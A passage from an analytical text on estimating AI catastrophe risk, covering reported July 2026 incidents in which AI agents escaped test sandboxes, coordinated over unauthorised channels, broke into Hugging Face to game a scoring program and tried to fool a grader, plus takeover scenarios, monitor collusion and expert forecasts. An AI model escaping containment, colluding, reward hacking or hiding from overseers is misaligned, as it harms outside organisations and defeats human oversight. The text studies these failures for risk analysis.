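A cause shared by several *routes* has the opposite effect and lowers the total. If the three routes of 1.2% each depended on the same rare event and always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 1.2%, not 3.6%. So an analyst has to look for shared causes both within and between routes.

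Sienicki and Sienicki warn that several safeguards may also fail together if they rely on the same model, data or infrastructure, so the number of safeguards is a poor measure of a system's safety. For example, two AI reviewers built on the same model could overlook the same mistake.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. In such a test, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test should take place entirely in a sandbox, an isolated environment made of virtual computers.

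OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to a research model the company never intended to release. Many copies of the model were working on separate tasks, without permission to use the internet or contact one another. They got around both restrictions and used a shared internal service as a message board. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used unauthorised channels. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

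They did it to get a better score. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task. But they had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

The following table shows how the barriers did in OpenAI's case.

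| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training against such behaviour | Failed in most of the agents involved. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. |
| Isolation | Failed. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about. |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Absent. OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on these tests. |
| Reporting within the company | Failed. A team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not grasp their significance. |
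| Hugging Face's own security | Partly held. The company caught the attack and contained it. |
| OpenAI's security alarm | Worked, but only on 19 July. |

Hugging Face did well to disclose the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it and five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). But its defences were only partly responsible for ending the attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents, including those coordinating the others, stopped all at once early on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. An analyst should not record that a barrier held if the attackers may have stopped for another reason.

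Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, about 1 in 23,500, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left them connected, so they did not have to break out of the test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

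The three Claude models involved behaved differently when it began to look as if their targets were real. The oldest recognised this and carried on. The second suspected it, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they do not establish that newer models are better at this. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

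The failures at both companies had a shared cause. To measure what the models could do, each company had left out safeguards that protect the versions its customers use, which removed several barriers at once. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also calculates that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This second finding somewhat favours OpenAI, because it is based on the monitoring system the company had in August, after it had studied the incident.

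The investigation had a similar weakness. Some of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but Platformer reports that they were not confident they would have noticed.

### What a catastrophe would have needed

In the invented example about the power grid, the first step has now happened, so its probability rises from the guessed 0.5 to 1. If the other figures stay the same, the probability of the route doubles to 2.4%. The remaining steps did not happen. The agents lost their access within days, they did not attack anything people need to stay alive, and there is no report of anyone being hurt.

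Cotra has a different route in mind, in which agents first take over the AI company. They would have to hide from people, whereas the agents in this case mostly tried to fool a scoring program. They would need to keep a secret group of copies running on the company's computers, bring newer and more capable models into the group, and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would then have to hand more and more of its work to these models, and governments and armies would have to come to depend on them. The agents could seize power by force only after all this had happened.

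She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. She bases this on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were, and how far they went to deceive. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, agents had disguised commands as other commands. Nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover, and her figure doesn't mean that a takeover is more than 50% likely. She expects that within six months models will be able to set up a secret deployment of this kind, which would be only an early step.

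According to Veiga, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That would be a disaster, but an analyst would still need to explain how it could lead to any of the three existential endpoints.

### Sudden takeover, successor models and the "hot mess"

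Stories of AI catastrophe differ in how many chances people would have to intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes few. Their AI, Sable, manipulates its own training to strengthen the aims it already has, then copies itself out of the company. People searching for a cure give it computing power, which makes it still more intelligent, until it no longer needs them. Almost everything depends on a sudden jump in ability, after which downstream barriers would hardly matter. For this kind of risk, Chin therefore puts the main measures upstream, such as halting development when models come close to automating AI research.

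Chin also observes that people who warn of a sudden takeover seldom describe the physical steps, because they see disaster as the default result of building a superintelligence. The nearest precedent offered is the 1973 coup in Chile, where an elected government that had gained votes six months earlier could do little once the army turned against it. The coup shows how quickly a powerful group can take over, but not that an AI could do the same.

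*AI 2027* is a more gradual scenario, in which models help to build their successors. Agent 4, which is badly misaligned, deceives its developers and makes sure that Agent 5 is even more misaligned. In his essay on Windows on Theory, Barak suggests thinking of this as a continuous process in which misalignment either grows or shrinks, since it is unlikely to stay exactly the same. In an example with invented numbers, misalignment that grows by 20% each generation leaves the tenth successor about six times as misaligned as the original, while misalignment that shrinks by 20% leaves it about a tenth as misaligned. Real misalignment isn't a single number, as Barak acknowledges, but the example shows why a small flaw matters more when models train their successors. People can check whether misalignment is growing by testing every new model before it starts work on the next one.

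Barak illustrates his "hot mess" with a story in which only the last step is a catastrophe. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies keep it for their richest clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The American government panics and restricts new models to use within the laboratories and for national security. Rumours spread about what these secret models can do, China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

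The early signs would be widely reported, but each would also have a harmless explanation. There is no one obvious barrier to the "hot mess", although better relations between the countries would help even if somebody got the technical work wrong. Almost any bad outcome would fit the scenario, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. The story is very unlikely to come true in detail, but Barak offers it as one example of a large family of scenarios, and the chance that at least one of them comes true could be much higher.

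### Would AI systems seek power?

The first two stories assume that a capable AI would try to gain power over people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the case for this, starting from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
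3. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until all of humanity has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad concentrates on *instrumental convergence*, an idea behind the third and fourth premises. Whatever an agent's final goal is, power would probably help it reach that goal, so many different agents would be likely to seek power. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The third claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other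 things. Carlsmith's argument needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first.

One argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad agrees that they will be, to some degree, but notes that misalignment can be as minor as valuing green tea slightly too much. The well-known examples of worse failures mostly come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. A common worry is that an AI told to cure cancer quickly would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. When Thorstad tried this scenario on GPT-4o, by then an old model, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

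Another defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define the power of an agent in situation $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$R(s)$ is the reward the agent gets in its present situation, and $V^*(s)$ is the total it could collect from there by acting optimally. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the rewards the agent might care about, and the fraction keeps the result finite. Power in this sense is how well the agent could do in future across many possible goals.

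Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards, keeping more options open gives an agent at least as much power. In a simplified example, an agent can move to any one of five situations and stay there, and one of the five is being switched off. If someone assigns five different rewards to these situations at random, being switched off gets the best reward only one time in five, so most such agents would avoid it.

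Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Second, the result would be easy to get around. If the designers replaced "off" with a large set of harmless situations that the agent could never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents prefer to go there. If that seems absurd, it must be because counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Third, a real agent acts on the goals it has, not on a random shuffle of them. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take existential risk seriously, also deny that the theorem shows that trained systems will seek power.

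These objections work well against the theorem, but the informal argument is easier to defend. A model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it should not harm outside infrastructure and paused, then continued after another agent wrote "GO". OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. This is good evidence for Thorstad's second claim but no evidence for the third, since none of the agents tried to disempower anyone on a large scale.

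The number of systems that would have to seek power also matters. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about "some" misaligned systems, while Thorstad's third claim concerns a wide range of agents. If companies run millions of agents, some could seek power even if the tendency is rare, although a few would be easier to stop than a majority. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which leaves open whether it exists. Other routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist attack or Barak's war between rivals, don't require an AI that seeks power.

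### Is misalignment still "bounded"?

Barak's claim that present misalignment is "bounded" is more optimistic than it may sound. If models go wrong only in ways related to their current task, a model assigned to monitor another has no reason to conspire with it. Developers could then use strong models as monitors and catch more failures by adding more of them, whereas extra monitors would be useless if the models shared a secret aim.

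Anthropic's incidents fit this picture. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The Hugging Face incident fits less well. The attack began as an attempt to pass a test, which is a fairly bounded goal, but agents with different tasks cooperated without permission. According to Cotra, some gave up their own chance of success to find out something useful for the others. The incident doesn't refute Barak's claim about monitors, because all of these agents were taking the same test and none had the job of monitoring the rest, but it does make collusion between models easier to imagine.

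"Bounded" describes the model's aim, and a model with a modest aim can still do a lot of damage. Barak himself says that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful when the stakes are high.

### Cyber harm or extinction?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport draws a different conclusion from the summer's events. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He attributes the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's recklessness. In his account, the company took a common technology, removed the restrictions and ran it with poor containment, which he compares to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway. He expects more incidents of this sort, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and thinks ordinary care would prevent them.

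He is right about the lack of care. Several of the barriers that failed were easy to put in place, and OpenAI has since introduced many of them and paused part of its training. But recklessness explains only why the first barriers failed, and doesn't limit how much damage could follow. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that calling the episode a testing error plays down the fact that a misaligned AI went rogue. The behaviour came from the models, even if better barriers would have contained it. OpenAI also expects that other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon have similar abilities. Some of the people who run those models will have no interest in containing them.

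Newport's claim about superintelligence is harder to defend than it would have been two years ago, because AI agents have moved quickly from tasks of an hour to tasks of more than a day. But a catastrophe could happen even if he is right. One reader replied that large groups of agents could do immense harm without being superintelligent, because they can exploit weaknesses faster than people can repair them. The hypothetical path to catastrophe through the power grid requires only agents of this kind.

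His doubts apply more strongly to extinction, where the final steps remain vague. In a comment on Cotra's post, a reader asked how the agents would take over, listed seven possibilities from robots to nuclear weapons, and judged that most would not be available within six months. Cotra later added an explanation in which governments and armies already depend on the AI systems. Such dependence is possible, but it would take time and a great many human decisions.

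If Newport is right, better isolation and monitoring should reduce such incidents to a minor nuisance, whereas Cotra's view implies that agents will at some point start hiding from the staff and that some will survive an attempt to remove them. A year with few reported incidents would favour Newport's view only if outsiders could check the companies' own systems, because agents that had learned to hide could produce the same result.

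## Estimating how likely the outcomes are

For a harm that is already happening, the best guide to its probability is usually its past frequency. An analyst divides the number of cases by the number of opportunities and assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. Anthropic, for example, found intrusions in about 1 in 23,500 of its own test runs. That rate is useful for planning the next hundred thousand runs if the models and the test environment stay much the same. A bank can estimate its losses from voice-cloning fraud similarly, but it has to allow for victims who never report the crime.

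The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be estimated from its past frequency, because a few years without one are weak evidence that it is unlikely. Even if the chance were 50% a year, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of four years without a catastrophe. The record also comes from older models, which could do much less. The lack of precedents is reflected in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, where experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power than about risks with some history, such as cybercrime.

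People who need a probability anyway usually model the outcome from its parts, question experts in a structured way, or hold a forecasting tournament.

### Models built from parts

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps on a route is the simplest model of this kind. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, starts from a list of characteristics instead. Six of them would help AI systems take over the world: making themselves more intelligent, planning against opposition, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and being economically productive. The seventh is having goals that would lead to a takeover with catastrophic results. The risk is then

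$$R = P_T(C_1 \ldots C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

$P_T$ is the probability that the six abilities are enough for a takeover, and $P_K$ is the probability that the systems have such dangerous goals.

Baum does not put numbers into this equation because nobody knows which abilities a takeover would require. The seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient, so a numerical result would suggest more precision than the model supports. Baum concluded that the language models of 2024 fell well short of what a takeover might need, but those models are now long out of date.

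The list has remained more useful than the conclusion because an analyst can reassess its entries for each new generation of models. The hacking entry looks very different after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the first entry looks different now that AI does a growing share of AI research. The evidence on dangerous goals has changed less.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The Delphi study is the most detailed attempt so far to get such probabilities from experts. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran its three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

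For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert might put 5 points on "negligible", 15 on "minor", 35 on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 15 on "catastrophic". The published chance of a catastrophe is the average number of points the experts put on "catastrophic". This is better than asking only for the most likely outcome, which would hide the difference between an expert who rules out a catastrophe and one who gives it a 15% chance.

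The experts made these estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The following table shows the chance of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
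|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

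The order of the top five means little because their average severities are all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. They are also not the five most likely catastrophes. The estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have been about 17% without them, well above the estimate for false information.

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. A narrow interval means the average is stable, but the average could still be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, rather than as real-world frequencies.

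The drop between the two scenarios is also hard to interpret. The team kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid influencing the answers, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a strict licensing law. The largest drops were among risks that started high, but those also had the most room to fall.

### Who the experts were

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people who were in their database or recommended by other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other respondents probably came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. All respondents needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. People who choose this kind of career and volunteer for this kind of survey are probably more worried about AI than the average AI researcher.

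Participants also rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, which may be the ones that worry them most. The number of people who knew about a risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, so its estimate depends on a small group. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

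All 272 experts could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%. This agrees with the main results, so it is fairly safe to put these two risks at the top of a list. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but only 20th for severity, perhaps because people worry about things that the severity scale measures poorly.

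### Why the 24 percentages don't add up

It is tempting to combine the figures into a total. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

or 85%. But the risks are not independent, and their categories overlap. If every catastrophe on the list were really the same event, the total would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The study did not ask for a joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that one of the catastrophes will probably happen.

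News coverage can also obscure the fact that a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe in this study even if nobody dies. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" and gives the full definition only later. It also implies that all five risks in the table stayed above 10% with mitigations, although one of them, competitive dynamics, fell to 7%.

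### The forecasting tournament

Experts on a subject are not necessarily good at predicting it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 therefore brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%.

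The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The gap shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how divided experts are in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed.

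Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers when it was written. Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%.

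Specialists can correctly predict that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong about what it will do to people, including whether it will cause extinction. Across all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and clean energy, specialists answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The participants who did best on these questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than those who did worst.

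The check also found that individual participants did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that assumes no change does well on such questions until one of the events happens. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, so combining many people's forecasts gives a better starting point than using any one famous person's number. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, when the Delphi study's period also ends.

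The tournament's forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi figures. Much of the difference could come from the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which required 800 million deaths. Some of it probably comes from who answered, since specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require a study that asks both groups the same question.

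### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than a Delphi panel, though each person spends less time on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers, so a newspaper could correctly report either 5% as the typical researcher's figure or 16% as the average.

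The choice of respondents can affect the average estimate even more than the method of averaging. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. They attribute the difference largely to the kind of people who attend such an event, though they also changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later.

Critics suspect a similar bias in the survey of researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, declined to take part because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they invited about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk, and that 15% responded. Different wordings of the question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly ever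 thought about the effects of very intelligent machines.

This last result is good evidence against the claim that worried people inflated the figure, but it also raises doubt about what the figure means. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may just be what a researcher writes for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Someone unused to probabilities might write 5% where a careful forecaster would write 0.01%. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

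In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). In the same survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

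The results of the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Researchers may also worry about extinction without naming it first. The newer survey has a weaker sample, too. Its reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started it, but the 4,260 analysed responses come from only about 4% of the people invited.

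*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. In that survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Answers to the second question correlated with answers to many others. If beliefs about timing cause much of the disagreement, the fast progress since the survey should have changed some minds, so old surveys are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

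*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned in the newest survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This suggests a good deal of concern, but it is a view about policy and can't be converted into a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% might favour a slowdown, but so might someone who puts it at 1% and thinks the benefits can wait.

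### Three figures from September 2026

In September 2026, several people who had worked on frontier models publicly gave their own estimates. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and, as Veiga reports, estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, putting the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

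Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team a few days later to join METR. He has long put the probability of losing control of AI at over 20%, according to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (Liu, 2026).

| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Human extinction | Within a decade | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
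| Engels | Loss of control | Not stated | Over 20% |

Engels is not necessarily more pessimistic than the other two, because people could lose control of AI without everyone dying, and his figure may cover a much longer period. He called the possibility of enormous harm within five years frightening but gave no number for it, so his 20% should not be read as a five-year estimate.

Changing the period of an estimate can greatly change the annual risk it implies. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years, but then describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030. If the annual risk is constant, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% over four years is about 2.6% a year.

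All three know far more than the public about how these systems behave, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. But none of them published a calculation, and because they chose to speak up, they are not a random sample of their colleagues. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees tend to be more concerned. This would be important if an anonymous survey confirmed it.

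Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Baum finds this plausible but notes that corporations have usually downplayed risks to avoid regulation and damage to their reputation. The marketing motive is an especially poor explanation for warnings from people who resigned from these companies.

### If the argument is wrong

Very low estimates have a different problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in 2010. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, this is the probability *if the argument is sound*. The argument might contain a mistaken theory, a false assumption or a slip in the calculation, and the disaster could then be much more likely. Taking this into account gives

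$$P = (1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

Here $p$ is the argument's estimate, $f$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, and $q$ is the probability of the disaster if it is. Suppose the estimate is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 100 in that case. Then

$$P = 0.999 \times 0.000000001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the argument to get from one in a billion to one in a trillion would change almost nothing. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would fail only one time in a million, and the risk would fall to about 1 in 100 million. If the two arguments shared an assumption, much of this benefit would disappear.

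The correction matters for the sceptics' 0.12% as well. Suppose they accept a 10% chance that their reasons are wrong and that the worried group's 20% is right. Their estimate should then be

$$0.9 \times 0.0012 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.021$$

or about 2%, roughly 17 times as high. The same doubt on the other side would lower the worried group's 20% only to about 18%. So a little modesty moves a very low estimate a long way and a high one hardly at all. Some sceptics may already have included this doubt in their number, however, in which case the correction would count it twice.

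The correction's weak point is $q$, which is usually a guess. A mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. If $q$ were one in a million, the probability of disaster in the first example would be only about two in a billion. Someone who uses the correction to argue for concern therefore needs a reason to think that disaster would be fairly likely if the reassuring argument failed. The correction limits how confident anyone can be that a risk is tiny, but it cannot show that the risk is high. Baum draws the modest conclusion from this work that catastrophic risks can deserve analysis even if experts agree that they are minimal, because the experts may be mistaken.

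### What the numbers can be used for

Some people think nobody should give such probabilities. Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it, and that the discussion distracts from what AI companies are doing now. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Newport thinks the danger comes from unsupervised agents with hacking tools, a narrow class that companies could simply stop building.

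These critics are right that the numbers are not measurements. But as AI Impacts points out, any decision to hurry or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about its risks. A company that releases a model without further safeguards, for example, is acting as if the risk were low, even if no one has written down a figure. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guesses.

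Rough numbers are good enough for ranking risks if the differences are large and the same people rated every risk on the same scale. The Delphi results give some reason to look at weapons and cyberattacks before false information, but not to put dangerous capabilities (21.5%) ahead of weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Rough numbers are less suitable for deciding whether a risk has crossed a fixed limit. MIT's summary of the study calls a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks, but the study's notes say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

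Analysts can also use probability estimates to test how much a decision depends on them. In an invented example, people's estimates of the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe range from 0.2% to 20%, and a safeguard would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. The safeguard would then be worth between $2 million and $200 million. If it costs $1 million, it is worth buying at any estimate in that range, so people don't need to settle their disagreement first. If it costs $50 million, they do, because it is worth buying only if the probability is above 5%. Analysts can use this method to find where further research on the probability would be worth the effort.

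These estimates are too imprecise for exact cost-benefit calculations. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct, since 0.1% of the world's population is more than eight million people, and it fairly shows why a small reduction could be worth having. How plausible that reduction is, though, depends on the estimate of the total risk. If the estimate is 20%, mathematicians would have to remove one two-hundredth of the risk, but if it is 0.12%, they would have to remove more than four fifths, which no single research programme is likely to do.

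## Dividing effort between present harms and possible catastrophes

Ranking harms by likelihood and severity doesn't determine how much of a limited budget should go to harms that people are suffering now and how much to catastrophes that may never happen. Researchers in *AI ethics*, who mostly study problems such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions, have argued about this for years with researchers in *AI safety*, who mostly study how capable systems could fail, help criminals or escape control. "AI safety" in this sense is narrower than safety research in general.

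### The charge of distraction

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, say in a passage from their book that Carlini quotes that people working on current harms start from civil and human rights, while AI safety starts from a concern about "fake scenarios". Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists current harms such as wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by software that manages workers, and the often traumatic job of labelling data for AI companies. They think talk of extinction directs regulators towards imaginary dangers, which benefits the companies. They still thought so in May 2026, when *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on extinction.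 Bender said she thought superintelligence would never arrive.

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to let the "bugbear of existential risk" distract them from more immediate harms. In a 2023 post quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. The two have since argued that AI is a "normal" technology comparable to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to Carlini, Kapoor now regrets the book's warning and has said publicly that he wishes he had not used the word "detract".

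If Bender and Hanna are right, work on extinction risk is wasted even if it distracts nobody, so the argument with them has to be about how likely extinction is. Narayanan's objection could be right even if the danger is real, because it depends on how that work affects where people's attention and money go, which researchers can study.

### What the headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines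 in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table below shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
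| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
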